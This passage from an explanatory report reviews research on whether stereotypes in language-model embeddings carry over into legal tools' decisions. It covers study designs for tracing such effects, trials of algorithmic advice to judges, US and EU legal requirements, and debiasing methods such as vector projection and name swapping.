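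The decisions usually became fairer, but often only slightly. In one test, a classifier used Llama's vectors to predict who earned more than $50,000. The gap between the shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners fell from 30.2 to 29.9 percentage points. That is a reduction of about 1%, even though nearly 90% of the measured stereotype had disappeared.

Most of that gap probably came from the records, not the language model. A plain logistic regression that used the same records without a language model had an even larger gap, 32.6 points. The records contain differences between men's and women's incomes, and a classifier trained to predict those incomes will learn those differences. Changing the language model's associations about who struggles with loans can't do much to prevent this.

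When the researchers fine-tuned the language models to make the predictions themselves, 23 of 27 fairness comparisons improved. Differences in positive predictions and in error rates each improved in eight of nine cases, a statistically significant result (p = 0.019 for each). Differences in accuracy improved in seven of nine, which was not significant (p = 0.089). These tests count only the direction of each change, not its size. They also treat the nine cases as independent, although the cases reuse the same three models and three sets of records.

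One of the larger exceptions was on German credit records, where retraining Llama raised the difference in positive predictions from 5.0 to 11.8 points. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish a direct relationship, or that less stereotyping always means less unfairness. Their study is still the best evidence here that weakening a stereotype in fairly modern models can make decisions somewhat fairer.

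### Chilean surnames and legal aid

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested eight language models with ten Chilean surnames that signal high social status, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, since high-status surnames also tend to be rare. Each model answered 1,032 prompts.

To measure the association, X asked the models what kind of university and secondary school a person with each surname had attended, and had them divide 100 probability points among the possible answers. The models gave high-status answers 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight models. All eight also gave high-status answers more points for elite surnames than for rare ones, so the difference wasn't only due to elite surnames being unusual.

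To test the models' decisions, X created 192 profiles of invented people seeking university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, each with four pieces of relevant evidence. The models scored each profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name.

The surnames made almost no difference. In five models, the effect was small enough to pass an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies within limits chosen in advance, here a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Two other models gave results too imprecise to pass, but neither showed a detectable preference for elite surnames. The remaining model, Llama 4 Maverick, favoured them slightly, by 0.095 standard deviations. X reports no significant advantage for elite surnames in the legal-aid cases, though a single setting provides less evidence than all four together.

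Gemini 3.6 Flash is the clearest example of a biased association that did not predict discrimination. It had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its average scores for elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.201. This correlation is much less informative than the small effects themselves. With eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is compatible with a strong link in either direction, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The sign also depends on the units, since the standardised effects that X also reports give a correlation of about −0.19.

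The association also had little to predict. If nearly every model has an effect close to zero, the remaining differences between models are mostly noise, which the association can't predict. X also compared 80 combinations of model and surname pair and found a correlation of 0.065. This estimate is more precise but has the same problem.

One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, did react to names in another way. It scored profiles lower when they included a name, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A test of social status would not have predicted this. An office that compared only named applicants might not notice it either, but the penalty would matter if some applications arrived without names.

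The experiment has limits beyond the number of models. X had planned to repeat the runs, try an English version and test one model through another provider, but cancelled these checks because the project had exceeded its $6.75 budget. The association test also used the models' answers, not their vectors. The experiment therefore shows that a stereotype a model can express need not affect its legal-aid decisions, but it can't show whether a stereotype in an embedding affects them.

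### Why the studies disagree

Fine-tuning can override an association. If surnames don't help predict the labels, training is unlikely to give them much weight, whatever associations the vectors contain. Sivakumar and colleagues, who only changed the prompt, point out that most earlier studies that found little transfer had fine-tuned their models.

The results from Arzaghi and colleagues partly fit this explanation. On employment records, weakening the stereotype reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women by 2.6 to 9.5 points when a simple classifier used the model's vectors without fine-tuning them for the task. With fine-tuning, the reduction was only 0.1 to 0.3 points. But on income records, the gap in positive predictions fell slightly more in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can also add bias, since a tool trained on unfair past decisions will repeat them even if it starts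 with neutral vectors.

How much a model's associations bias its decisions also depends on how much evidence the case provides. In half of the WinoBias sentences, the grammar allows the pronoun to refer to either occupation. Changing the pronoun's gender in those sentences shifted Llama 3 8B's rate of choosing an occupation by an average of 49 percentage points. In the other half, the grammar determines which occupation the pronoun refers to, and the shift was 7 points.

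The Chilean profiles left the models much less to guess, because the evidence was complete and the main version specified how much weight to give each part. X also tested a version without the weights and again found no reliable preference for elite surnames. So a loosely worded instruction may not be enough for a stereotype to affect the decision when the evidence is complete. A fairer test of that explanation would remove some of the evidence.

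Harašta and colleagues' custody experiment came closer to such a test. The models were given a short story about a divorce, which didn't determine what percentage of the time each parent should get, and the names Adam and Eve clearly affected some models' answers.

Safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful or prejudiced answers, may hide associations from anyone who asks about them directly. In X, GPT-5.4 Mini always said that a surname was not enough to go on when that answer was allowed, but favoured elite surnames by 41 points when it had to give probabilities. An auditor who used only the first type of question would have missed this preference.

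A hidden association could still affect decisions. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, warn that models with little open prejudice can still show subtle bias in their work. They cite research by Bai and colleagues, who asked models to match words such as "career" and "home" with names such as Ben and Julia. The models' matches predicted biased behaviour better than scores computed from embeddings did. In GPT-5.4 Mini, though, the hidden association produced no detectable preference in the decisions.

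Training a model to follow instructions does not necessarily remove much bias. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. The average bias fell from 41 to 34 points in Mistral 7B and from 31 to 29 in Falcon 40B, and the same occupations remained the most biased. Those models are old and fairly weak, while X tested much newer ones, which may also be why the two studies disagree. Even among the older models, Llama 3 70B was far less biased on ambiguous sentences than the 8B version (17 points versus 49).

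### Which findings apply to which legal tools

No study described here tested legal embeddings for a stereotype and then checked whether it affected a legal decision. The table compares each legal use with the most similar conditions that researchers have tested.

| Legal use | Nearest tested conditions | Likely effect of a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Recording who won from a clear order | Sentences where the grammar settles the answer | Small |
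| Working out whose motion the judge granted when the text is unclear | Ambiguous WinoBias sentences | Possibly large |
| Forecasting an outcome after training on past cases | Predictions from credit and census records | Probably smaller than the effect of bias in the past cases |
| Ranking documents for disclosure | Hate speech detection | Hard to predict from an association score |
| Screening complete legal-aid applications | Chilean profiles | Close to zero on average |
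| Searching case law | None | Unknown |

Case search is the hardest use to judge from this evidence. A simple search tool ranks passages directly by cosine similarity, so an association can affect the output more easily than it would through a classifier, which could learn to ignore a surname. But the tool compares whole passages with a query, and a WEAT score for a few word lists may not show which passages will move or in which direction, as Dutta's crime reports suggested.

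In document triage, the risk may change during a single lawsuit as lawyers label more documents and the classifier gives more or less weight to names. An association score taken before the review can't capture this change, because it depends only on the vectors, which may stay the same throughout.

For legal-aid screening, the Chilean result is reassuring only if the software receives similarly complete information. Real applicants often leave out important facts, and the model in the Missouri pilot often failed to ask for them. A tool that decides without those facts has to guess more, which makes it closer to a model reading an ambiguous sentence than to one scoring a full Chilean profile.

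## Designing a study that links an embedding to a legal decision

A study has to establish five links to show that a stereotype in an embedding harms someone through a legal tool. The table lists them for the hypothetical motion tool.

| Link | Measurement | Comparison | Likeliest false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Gap in closeness to "granted" and "denied" | Equally common surnames from two groups, within one type of motion | The tool's output will differ in the same way |
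| A component's output | Share of granted motions that the classifier recognises | The same orders with only the surname changed | The embedding caused the difference |
| What the lawyer sees | Success rate on the screen | The rate that human readers get from the same orders | Any change in the classifier's scores changes the screen |
| What the lawyer decides | Share of lawyers who advise settling | Lawyers who see a different rate for the same file, at random | Lawyers who agree with the tool are following it |
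| What happens to the client | Money the client ends up with, after costs | Similar clients whose lawyers saw the accurate rate | A changed decision left the client worse off |

An effect can disappear at any step between the embedding and the legal decision. For example, when an order is plainly worded, a surname may slightly lower the classifier's probability of "granted", but the tool will still record a win. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make a similar point in *Man and Machine* about the scores that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A score can predict well without predicting better than judges do, and even an excellent score changes little if judges ignore it.

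Someone who only wants to know whether a tool is safe can skip the embeddings and start with what the tool shows its users, but a developer who wants to fix the tool has to know which part causes the problem.

### Testing whether the embedding is the cause

A counterfactual swap shows whether changing a surname changes the tool's answer, provided that the tool always gives the same answer to unchanged text. But the embedding model may not be the only part of the tool that processes the surname. The program that identifies who filed the motion also processes it, and a crude keyword rule could mistake the surname "Won" for the motion's outcome. In a chatbot, the language model processes the surname too.

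A tester can separate these routes by swapping only the vector. The order keeps its original surname, and every other part of the tool reads that version. The classifier, however, gets the vector that the embedding model computes from the version with the other surname. Here are some invented results for 1,000 orders that granted a motion:

| What the tester changes | Grants missed only with the Hispanic surname | Grants missed only with the European surname | Net effect |
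|---|---|---|---|
| The surname everywhere | 35 | 15 | 2.0 points |
| Only the vector | 25 | 10 | 1.5 points |
| Everything except the vector | 12 | 7 | 0.5 points |

Most of the effect passes through the embedding. (The last two rows need not add up to the first, because the parts of a tool can interact.)

This still doesn't prove that a stereotype in the embedding is the cause, because the classifier learns its weights from labelled orders. If the people who labelled them made more mistakes on one group's motions, the classifier could learn to give lower scores to that group's surnames with any embedding that distinguishes the names.

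To test for that, the developer has to replace the embedding with one that lacks the association. One way to make it is to replace each party's surname in the same opinions with a name drawn at random from both groups' lists, then train new vectors on the result. The surnames' vectors will then no longer reflect how each group's cases turned out.

A new training run of the embedding gives every number in a vector a new meaning, so the developer has to retrain the classifier on the same labelled orders with the same settings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues likewise kept each application's standard published settings when they altered the word vectors.

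Retraining can change the results by itself, so the test also needs a control embedding, trained on the original opinions from a different random start. If the swap effect is about 2 points with the control and 0.5 with the replacement, and the gap persists over several retrainings of each, the association is very probably the cause.

The replacement must also change the embedding substantially. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided a popular method that deletes a "gender direction" from the vectors, because words keep their old neighbours after the deletion. The researchers expected the method to lower the WEAT score without changing what the application does. If a developer used such a method and the tool's output stayed the same, that would be weak evidence that the embedding had not influenced the output.

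*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* applies a name-swap test to a whole tool and reports a near-zero effect, which is the result a court would want to know. But the embedding could still slightly favour one group while the language model offset this by favouring another, so a developer who replaced either model would have to repeat the test.

### Deciding that an effect is too small to matter

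Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. In a trial with 100 decisions in each arm and a base rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily miss a large effect. The experiment with 72 law students on gender and case search had this problem.

To conclude that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to set the smallest effect that would matter, preferably before they see any data. For the motion tool, they can work it out from the client's money. In the earlier settlement example, the motion is worth $35,000 at the true success rate of 40%, and each point off the rate lowers its apparent value by $1,000. Suppose that settlement offers are spread evenly between $20,000 and $50,000, that lawyers follow the arithmetic, and that the tool understates the rate by *e* points:

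- The share of clients who wrongly settle is 1,000*e* / 30,000.
- Those clients lose 500*e* dollars each on average.
- The average loss over all clients is therefore about 17*e*² dollars.

An error of 1 point in the displayed rate costs the average client $17, and an error of 5 points costs $417. A firm that would ignore an average loss below $50 could set its limit at 1.7 points. In a court where 40% of motions succeed and one group files 80% of them, the displayed rate falls by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 points for each additional 1% of that group's grants that the classifier misses. The 1.7-point limit therefore allows a gap of about 5 points in the classifier's miss rate.

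That limit assumes the tool is otherwise accurate. If it already understates the rate by 4 points for everyone, a further point of understatement costs the average client about $150 instead of $17, because the loss grows with the square of the error. The limit is also based only on money. Someone who objects to unequal treatment even when nobody loses by it would set a lower limit.

The next step is an equivalence test, which uses two one-sided tests to rule out effects above the upper limit and below the lower limit. With the usual 5% threshold, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. For the 2-point effect in the swap test, the 90% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, well inside limits of −5 and 5. The 95% interval, from 0.6 to 3.4, excludes zero, so the effect is real but too small to matter to clients' money.

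The default-judgment study used limits of 2 percentage points for differences in accuracy between groups, and all the comparisons passed. The gap between women and men was the largest, at 0.76 points, but that comparison passed most clearly, probably because each case had four versions for each gender and only two for each racial group.

The 2-point limit is less strict than it sounds because the researchers averaged accuracy over seven legal requirements. A gap of 2 points would mean 14 more wrong answers in every 100 cases. The measure also doesn't account for who benefits from a mistake. A tool could be equally accurate for two groups of debtors while wrongly approving claims against one group and wrongly flagging claims against the other.

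### How many decisions a trial needs

To find out whether a different display changes lawyers' decisions, researchers can show one version to some lawyers and another version to others, at random. Suppose about half the decisions go each way, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ with a two-sided 5% test. The number of decisions needed in each arm is approximately:

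n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here *p* is the base rate, 0.5, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% threshold and the 80% power. For an equivalence test with the same power and a true effect of zero, they become 1.645 and 1.28.

| Difference | Decisions per arm to detect it | Decisions per arm to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 430 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1,710 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 10,700 |

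These figures assume that every decision is independent, which is wrong if the same lawyer makes several. A cautious lawyer will tend to advise settling in file after file, so the twentieth decision adds less information than the first. If each lawyer makes *m* decisions and sees only one version of the tool, researchers should multiply the sample by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correlation ρ measures how alike one lawyer's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different lawyers') to 1 (identical). With 20 decisions per lawyer and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 4,550 decisions per arm, or 456 lawyers in total. Giving each lawyer more files doesn't help much, because at this ρ, 50 lawyers can never provide more information than 500 independent decisions, however many files they read.

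Showing every lawyer both versions, on different files in random order, is much more efficient. Each lawyer's general caution then affects both arms equally, so about 160 lawyers are enough. However, lawyers may notice that the rates vary and stop trusting them. Files can also resemble one another, so a trial that gives everyone the same 20 files mostly shows what happens with those 20.

### How judges and lawyers respond to advice

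The best field evidence comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 hearings.

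The judge agreed with the formula's recommendation 75.5% of the time after seeing it and 69.9% of the time without seeing it. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement can't be attributed to the advice. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of hearings without the advice and 52% with it. When the formula recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of hearings without the advice and 11% with it. These shifts nearly cancelled out, and the overall rate of cash bail stayed at about 25%, so a study that measured only that rate would have missed the effect.

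The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. To measure accuracy, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to address the selective labels problem. Nobody can observe whether a person who got cash bail would have offended if released on a promise instead. The motion tool has the same problem, because a client who settles never learns whether the judge would have granted the motion. Random assignment lets researchers compare the two arms without knowing the unobserved outcome for each person.

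*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found only suggestive evidence that the advice widened an existing gap between the judge's treatment of women and men, with little effect on racial gaps. The assessment does not use gender as an input, so leaving a characteristic out of a tool may not prevent the tool from affecting groups differently. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the later finding of no change in error rates held across gender and race.

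Their review concludes that algorithmic advice has had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing tool shrank over time, contrary to fears of growing dependence. Judges there were also more likely to give longer sentences than the tool advised when the offender was Black. An unbiased tool can therefore still lead to unequal decisions, so a study should record when people depart from the advice and in whose cases.

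These findings may understate how much lawyers would rely on a motion tool. A bail judge has the defendant and the file in the room and can form a view without the score, but a lawyer would have to read hundreds of orders to check the tool's figure for how often a court grants a motion.

Checking was easier in the default-judgment study, in which 66 law students reviewed debt cases, some with the tool's recommendations and quotations from the file and some without. The tool raised average accuracy by 5.3 points and cut the time spent on each requirement by about a quarter. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right.

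Court staff might catch fewer than the students, who had up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's attorneys average four. The students were also more willing to reject claims than the court had been. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest field experiment, which randomised 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. Most got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes, and training in how to use it. The others got either the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, or the course alone. A district with the median level of exposure to trained users resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

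The researchers also compared opinions that the judges wrote before and after the experiment, and found little evidence that JudgeGPT changed gender or religious bias in the language. This is reassuring about the chatbot but hardly evidence about embeddings, because JudgeGPT finds its sources by keyword search. The comparison also measured bias in the language of the opinions, not in who won the cases.

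How much people rely on advice may depend on how the trial is designed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating a judge's tendency to follow an algorithm as fixed, and models it as something the experiment's design can change. A trial of the motion tool should therefore match ordinary use as closely as possible, including the time pressure and how often the tool is right.

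### A full design for the motion tool

The following design would test the allegation that the tool misses more wins for parties with Hispanic surnames, and that clients lose money as a result.

1. **Fix the limits.** Before running the tool, write down the allegation, the analysis and the smallest effects that matter. Here those are a gap of 5 points in the grants that the classifier finds and an error of 1.7 points in the displayed rate.

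2. **Establish the true outcomes.** Two lawyers read 2,500 orders without seeing the tool's answers, and settle any disagreements. If 40% of motions succeed, this produces about 1,000 grants. Compare the tool's answers with theirs for the real parties in each group, because the groups' orders may differ in more than the surnames.

3. **Swap the surnames.** Run each grant with a Hispanic and a European surname, drawn from at least 50 equally common names per group so that one odd name can't decide the result. As a baseline, also swap one European surname for another. Then repeat the test with only the vector swapped.

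4. **Replace the embedding.** Measure the association score in the tool's own vectors, build the replacement and control embeddings, and retrain the classifier about ten times with each. This step matters only for finding the cause, so researchers can leave it out if the surname swap has no appreciable effect.

5. **Recalculate the screen.** Compute each court's success rate from the tool's answers and from the human readers' answers. A 2-point gap in the classifier would lower the rate by about 0.64 points in a court where Hispanic parties file 80% of motions. After rounding, lawyers might see 39% instead of 40%, or no change at all. The average client would lose about $7, so the study could stop there. A 10-point gap would lower the rate by 3.2 points and cost about $170, which would justify a trial with lawyers.

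6. **Test the lawyers.** Give 160 lawyers 20 invented files each, drawn from a larger pool, with offers spread between $20,000 and $50,000. In a random half of each lawyer's files the tool shows 40%, and in the other half 35%. If lawyers followed the arithmetic exactly, the share advising settlement would rise from 50% to 67%. With 1,600 decisions per arm, the trial has a good chance of detecting a response only a third as strong.

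7. **Estimate the client's loss.** The researchers know what each invented motion is worth, so they can add up what the changed decisions cost.

The trial uses a 5-point error to represent a 3.2-point error because small differences take very large samples to detect. Scaling the result down to 3.2 points is risky, since lawyers might react to 35% but treat 37% as no different from 40%. A second trial with a smaller error would test whether the scaling holds.

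Observing the loss in real cases would be nearly impossible. If clients' results vary with a standard deviation of $40,000, detecting an average loss of $170 would take more than 800,000 clients in each arm. The study would also have to give some clients a rate that the researchers knew was wrong. The estimate from invented files is probably the best evidence available, but careful researchers would report that the loss was estimated rather than observed.

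### What US law requires

In the United States, a disparate-impact claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. The plaintiff must prove causation but not intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity is not enough unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes it.

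An association score would therefore prove very little in court. A surname swap on the whole tool, together with evidence that one group does worse in practice, would help far more. The plaintiff would not normally have to trace the effect to the embedding, because the challenged practice would be the use of the tool. Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated. Replacing the embedding could also help, because a plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity, and a replacement embedding that works equally well might be one.

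The motion tool's clients would struggle to bring such a claim. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act cover jobs and housing, not advice about motions. Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money, including many legal-aid offices, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private individuals can't use it to sue over disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Because the tool gives everyone in a district the same wrong rate, the plaintiffs would also have to show that Hispanic clients are concentrated in the districts with the largest errors.

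### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market) to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty, which is part of the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data, applies even if no one has proved that a bias changed a decision. An association score could therefore be a reason to investigate, even though it would prove little in a US court.

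These rules will not apply to court tools, or to the other high-risk systems in their group, until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published.

The Act's high-risk category covers tools intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, and similar tools for alternative dispute resolution. A motion tool sold to law firms therefore appears to fall outside it. According to examples published by the European Commission, a version that read a pending claim and suggested a decision to the judge from the outcomes of similar cases would fall inside it. The Commission would assess such a system as a whole, so it would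 still be high-risk even if the embedding model only found similar cases.

Case search can fall on either side of the high-risk boundary. In the Commission's examples, a tool that analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk. A database that judges can search by keyword or in ordinary language is not, because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Both could use the same embedding model and rank cases by the same cosine similarity, so a surname could affect both rankings in the same way. The examples do not settle the classification, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines on the subject, published in draft in May 2026, will not be binding even in their final form.

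Testing for bias can require data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to test for bias.

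One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A surname swap uses invented names, so a provider would normally have to try one first. The provider could justify using real people's ethnicity for a question that a swap can't answer, such as whether the tool misses more wins for one group than another in real court orders.

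## Reducing the bias and checking that it worked

A developer who finds that surnames or pronouns affect a legal tool's output can change the text the tool processes, the vectors, the training, the model or what the tool displays. Changing the text affects everything the tool does with it, while changing the display is usually less work and easier to undo.

### Changing the text

Removing people's names before the software embeds a document can reduce the bias. In the Czech custody experiment by Harašta and colleagues, replacing the names Adam and Eve with Parent1 and Parent2 narrowed the gap between the parents in three of the four models.

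The replacement for names has to preserve who did what. If software replaces every name with the same marker, "Garcia struck Lee after Lee called the police" becomes "PERSON struck PERSON after PERSON called the police", which is useless in a domestic violence case. Labels such as "Party A" and "Party B" solve that, but the software must then work out that "Garcia", "Maria" and "the respondent" are the same person. Matthews and colleagues suspect that this step is especially prone to bias. Lawyers also search by case name, so a search tool should keep the original text for keyword matching and remove names only from the copy it embeds.

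Removing names can create a new problem if the software misses some groups' names more often than others'. Suppose it misses 2% of European surnames and 10% of Hispanic ones. If the two groups' names are equally common, five of every six remaining names will be Hispanic, and a classifier could learn from them. Even perfect removal leaves clues in the other words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, warn that a classifier trained on biased hiring data could learn to favour men from such clues while being "oblivious" to gender.

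Developers who train their own classifier can swap names instead. Suppose judges granted 500 of 1,000 motions in orders with Group A surnames and 300 of 1,000 in orders with Group B surnames. For each order, the developer adds a copy that has a surname from the other group and the same outcome. Each group's surnames now appear in 2,000 orders, of which 800 are grants, so the surname alone no longer predicts the result.

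Adding swapped copies doubles the training data, leaves the embedding model unchanged and doesn't remove clues in the other words. The fix may not last, since Orgad and colleagues found that most of the bias in their balanced occupation model returned when they retrained its final layer. Swapping gender is harder than swapping surnames, especially in French, and can produce nonsense ("he was pregnant").

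Dropping old opinions is simpler, but Matthews and colleagues found that it left the association between African American surnames and "deny" about the same.

### Changing the vectors

The best-known way to edit finished vectors comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, by Tolga Bolukbasi and four colleagues. They started with ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and found the single direction that best captured the differences. Call this gender direction *g*, with length 1. For every word *w* that is not gendered by definition, they removed the part of its vector that lies along *g*, then rescaled what was left to length 1:

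w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / length of (w − (w · g)g)

For example, suppose vectors have three numbers, *g* is (1, 0, 0), and a positive first number means a word leans towards women. Let "she" be (0.8, 0.6, 0), "he" be (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and "carer" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). These vectors all have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosines.

- Before the change, "carer" has a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with "she" and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 with "he".
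- Removing the part along *g* leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which rescales to (0, 1, 0).
- "Carer" now has a cosine of 0.6 with both pronouns.

Real pairs of gendered words differ in more than gender, so a further step, equalising, adjusts each pair until every neutral word is equally close to both members. This also removes distinctions that matter in law. For example, "grandfather" can mean to exempt existing businesses from a new regulation, but "grandmother" has no such meaning.

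Bolukbasi and his co-authors also offer methods that keep more of the original vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, tested one on 88 stereotyped words they had not used to design it. The variance of those words' positions between "he" and "she" fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while scores on four standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

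Gonen and Goldberg showed that projection removes much less bias than it appears to. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards women or men and had a program sort them into two clusters using only their vectors. The clusters matched the original leanings of 99.9% of the words before projection and 92.5% afterwards. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 98% accuracy before projection and 89% afterwards, compared with 50% for random guessing. A rival method trains new vectors so that most of the gender information sits in one number, which users can drop. It did no better on the classifier test, where accuracy was 97%.

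The reason is that most words stay close to the same words after the projection. If "housekeeper" is added to the example at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), its cosine with "carer" is 0.87 before the projection and 0.80 after it. Neither word leans towards "she" any longer, but a classifier that learns to mark people down for "carer" will still mark them down for "housekeeper".

Some of that similarity is legitimate, since carers and housekeepers both work in other people's homes. Bolukbasi and his co-authors estimated gender's share of a similarity by how much the projection reduces it. In the example, that share is (0.87 − 0.80) / 0.87, or 8%. For "receptionist" and "softball" in their news vectors, it was 67%. The 92.5% figure therefore probably overstates how much stereotype is left, but it is good evidence that a classifier can still find gender in vectors that score zero on the gender direction.

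The result for legal vectors is even less encouraging. Sevim and colleagues applied the projection to six sets of vectors trained mostly on legislation. In Law2Vec, an existing set, nearly all the crime words they tested had leaned towards men. "Burglary", for example, scored −0.23 on a scale from −1 (male) to 1 (female). After the projection, the scores were zero to seven decimal places. Yet the 1,000 most gendered words in each set still formed clusters that matched their original leanings 97% to 100% of the time. The researchers couldn't apply the method to vectors from translated Japanese laws, which contained too few of the gendered word pairs it needs.

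The researchers also checked three uses of the vectors, including software that labels parts of speech and a classifier that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Both were about as accurate after the projection as before. The researchers did not compare the court predictions for women and men, so these checks don't show whether the projection made predictions fairer.

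The remaining check did compare genders, by having a model rate the emotion in sentences that differed only in the person's gender, such as "I made her feel angry". The gap between the average ratings shrank in 15 of 24 comparisons and grew in two, but it had never been more than 0.03, so it is hard to conclude much about legal tools from this check.

### Changing the training

Contextual models have no fixed list of word vectors to edit, so researchers usually fine-tune them to reduce bias. In the other Bilkent method, Bozdağ and colleagues fine-tuned legal BERT models on text from the European Court of Human Rights to weaken the gender bias that their template test measures. They used LexGLUE, a set of legal language tasks, to check that the models still worked. They also propose subtracting a bias penalty from a model's performance score, which would discourage developers from choosing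 a model on accuracy alone. Neither the template test nor LexGLUE compares a tool's errors for women and men.

El Kacemi and colleagues tested whether a change in training narrows the gaps between groups. They fine-tuned LegalBERT to predict, from the facts of a case, which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state had allegedly violated. They used 9,000 cases for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

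They drew on a theory from psychology, the Stereotype Content Model, in which people judge groups by their warmth (roughly, trustworthiness) and their competence. They listed 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "skilled" and "unskilled", and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ × average of max(0, cos(word, opposite) + 0.5)

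If "honest" and "deceptive" have a cosine of 0.3, the penalty for that pair is 0.8. It falls to zero once the cosine reaches −0.5, so training pushes the opposites apart. λ sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points, or seeds, and averaged the results:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 (1 is perfect) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
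| Gap in positive predictions, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in positive predictions, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Gap in error rates, gender | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Gap in error rates, ethnicity | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| Unfaithfulness of explanations | 0.128 | 0.170 |

Before the experiment, the researchers decided that a gap in positive predictions would have to fall by at least 0.05 to matter. Neither gap fell by close to that much at any of the four penalty strengths they tried. The changes in error rates went in opposite directions.

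The last row concerns explanations that score each word by how much it contributed to a prediction. To test them, the researchers kept only the 5% of words with the highest scores, hid the rest, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A small change means the high-scoring words were the ones that mattered. With the penalty, the change was larger in all five runs, and it was also larger when they kept 1% or 10% of the words. A different method of scoring the words gave a similar result. A lawyer who asked why the tool had flagged a case would therefore get a less reliable answer with the penalty than without it.

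Two controls help explain this. In one, the researchers paired the same words at random, so that "honest" might go with "unskilled". The gaps between groups again barely changed, and the explanations got worse by about as much (from 0.123 to 0.162). The damage therefore came from pushing words apart, whatever the words meant. In the other, they used pairs such as "man" and "woman", and for ethnicity paired minority terms with words like "citizen". The average gaps moved by 0.001 or less.

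El Kacemi and colleagues treat those gendered pairs as a test of conventional debiasing. This is doubtful because the penalty for these pairs pushes "man" away from "woman", whereas Bolukbasi's projection makes other words equally close to both. They acknowledge a similar limitation in their main penalty, which separates "honest" from "deceptive" but doesn't directly change how close either word is to the name of a group.

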